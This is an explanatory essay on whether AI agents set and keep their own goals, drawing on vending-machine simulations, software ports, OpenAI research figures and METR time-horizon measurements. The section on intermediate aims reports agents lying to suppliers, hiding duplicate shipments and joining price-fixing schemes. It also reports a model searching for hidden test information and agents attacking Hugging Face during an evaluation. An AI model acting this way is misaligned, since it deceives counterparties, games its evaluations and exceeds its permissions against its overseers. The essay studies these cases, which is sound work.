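A DeepSeek agent paid for a visit to add four items to a machine it had restocked the day before. The machine had earned 5 yuan since then, a seventh of the visit's fee. The agent kept the shelf full at the expense of profit, which is the purpose of restocking.

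GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake it had already corrected. On day 163 it requested four units of a product for each of four sites when only three units were left. It noticed the error and sent the three units to one site. Five days later it made the same four requests and corrected them in the same way. Shi and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are.

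Daily growth in assets was lower in a late month than in an early one in 13 of the 15 runs. Weather, holidays and stock levels had changed by then, so this doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn, but it gives no sign that months of experience made them better at running the business as a whole.

Each day's prompt repeated the instruction to maximise the agent's net assets, so even GPT-6.1 Sol's success is not evidence that an agent can keep such an aim for months without reminders.

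### Who keeps the aim in software projects

Software projects are the longest real jobs that agents do. In 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. The port covered 535,496 lines, and one engineer supervised about 50 workflows.

A port is an unusually well-specified project. The old program determines what the new one must do, its files provide a way to divide the work, and its tests can show when a part is finished. Many of the agents' apparent medium-term goals may therefore come from the old code. People also chose the overall aim, and the engineer was there to keep the workflows directed at it. The agents probably set many small subgoals themselves, such as which error to fix first, but the number of lines doesn't show how.

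OpenAI's figures on its own research staff show a similar division of labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the figures, states that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour "working days" per researcher per day, up from 0.5. Most of this work is done in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

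The agents were best at monitoring model training, succeeding 79 per cent of the time. Monitoring can go on for a long time, but it needs little more than one standing instruction. The agents succeeded only 29 per cent of the time at building environments for training and testing models, which usually takes more planning.

OpenAI's researchers said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. In pretraining, however, some staff had developed solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. If these accounts are accurate, agents occasionally help choose medium-term goals, but people still decide the purpose of the research.

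### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. Agents attempt many software tasks of different lengths, and METR fits a curve to their results. In its simplest form, the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This h is the 50 per cent time horizon. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80 per cent of ten-hour tasks, half of 40-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 160-hour tasks.

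In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Because that article relies partly on another news report, the figure of at least 16 hours is safer than the newest estimate of a working week.

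Both figures measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent held a goal, and an agent may finish much sooner. Some long tasks are also made up of many short ones. Checking 500 invoices might take a person a week, but an agent could go down the list and forget each invoice after checking it. Better accuracy at each step would also lengthen the horizon, even if the agent organised its goals in the same way as before.

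METR's tasks also come with an assigned goal and a way to score the result. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour clear-cut tasks and greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. OpenAI's figures partly support him. Its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March.

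By that measure, the agents' success rate drops below 50% on tasks of a few hours rather than a week. But the two sets of tasks differ, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

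The gap matters here because nobody has broken messy work into steps beforehand, so an agent has to find its own subgoals. An agent could also fail at messy work for other reasons, such as poor taste or missing background knowledge. To test for a hierarchy, an experimenter could cancel one requirement halfway through a long task and see whether the agent drops the work that served only that requirement and keeps the rest.

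### Intermediate aims that nobody assigned

Some of the best evidence that agents form their own subgoals comes from misconduct, because developers seldom ask for it.

In one Vending-Bench 2 run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number.

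The agent lied to get a lower price, which would help it maximise its bank balance as the prompt instructed, so the lie was subordinate to a larger goal over at least two steps. Grok 4.7 may have kept a subordinate goal for longer. After receiving duplicate shipments by mistake, it wrote in its notes a policy of hiding them from the supplier, which could then guide its behaviour long after the first shipment.

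The models received the same assignment but chose different means. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games against other agents, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, yet it earned more than any of the models that Andon Labs caught lying in these runs. The shared prompt cannot explain these differences, so they probably come from training. Bluffing about a rival's price is an old bargaining trick that appears often in human text, so the agents may have learned it there, although they chose when to use it.

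Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, the model looked for information about the hidden tests that would score its work. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, an intermediate goal that nobody had assigned.

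In all these cases, the aim the agents adopted was subordinate to their assigned task. Training may also have taught them to seek high scores in general, so their search for hidden tests may have been a habit rather than a new plan. The cases are good evidence that agents choose their own means, but weaker evidence that they learned to do so during the project.

### Agents without an assigned task

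An agent given no task must also find a top-level goal. Robots that choose what to practise according to their learning progress follow a rule their designers wrote. A language-model agent has no such explicit rule, so any goal it takes up must come from its training, its surroundings or chance.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (September 2025), Stefan Szeider let agents run continuously without an external task. They had a lasting memory and could respond to their own earlier output. Across 18 runs with six models, some agents took up projects and worked on them over several cycles, others investigated their own thought processes, and others developed theories about their own nature.

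Some models followed the same pattern in every run, which suggests that the pattern came from training. Each run of a model started with the same parameters and in much the same surroundings. If agents had developed their interests from events during a run, small early differences should have led runs of the same model in different directions. Some models may start projects when left alone because developers train them to produce useful work. The theorising may similarly come from the many human texts about machine minds, although this is harder to check.

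A trained inclination can still produce a real goal. An agent that decides to write a program, divides the work and finishes it over several cycles has pursued a goal that nobody gave it, at least not in detail. But the agent may have kept going largely because of its memory, since yesterday's notes about a half-written program make the next step obvious. Researchers could test this by erasing the notes partway through and seeing whether the agent returns to the same project, starts a similar one or does something unrelated.

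In Vending-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash decided that its business had failed, then begged for something to do and suggested searching for cat videos or writing a screenplay. It did neither in the published excerpts, although it had tools and hundreds of messages left. GPT-4o mini was also passive when it had little pressure to act. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, it sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.
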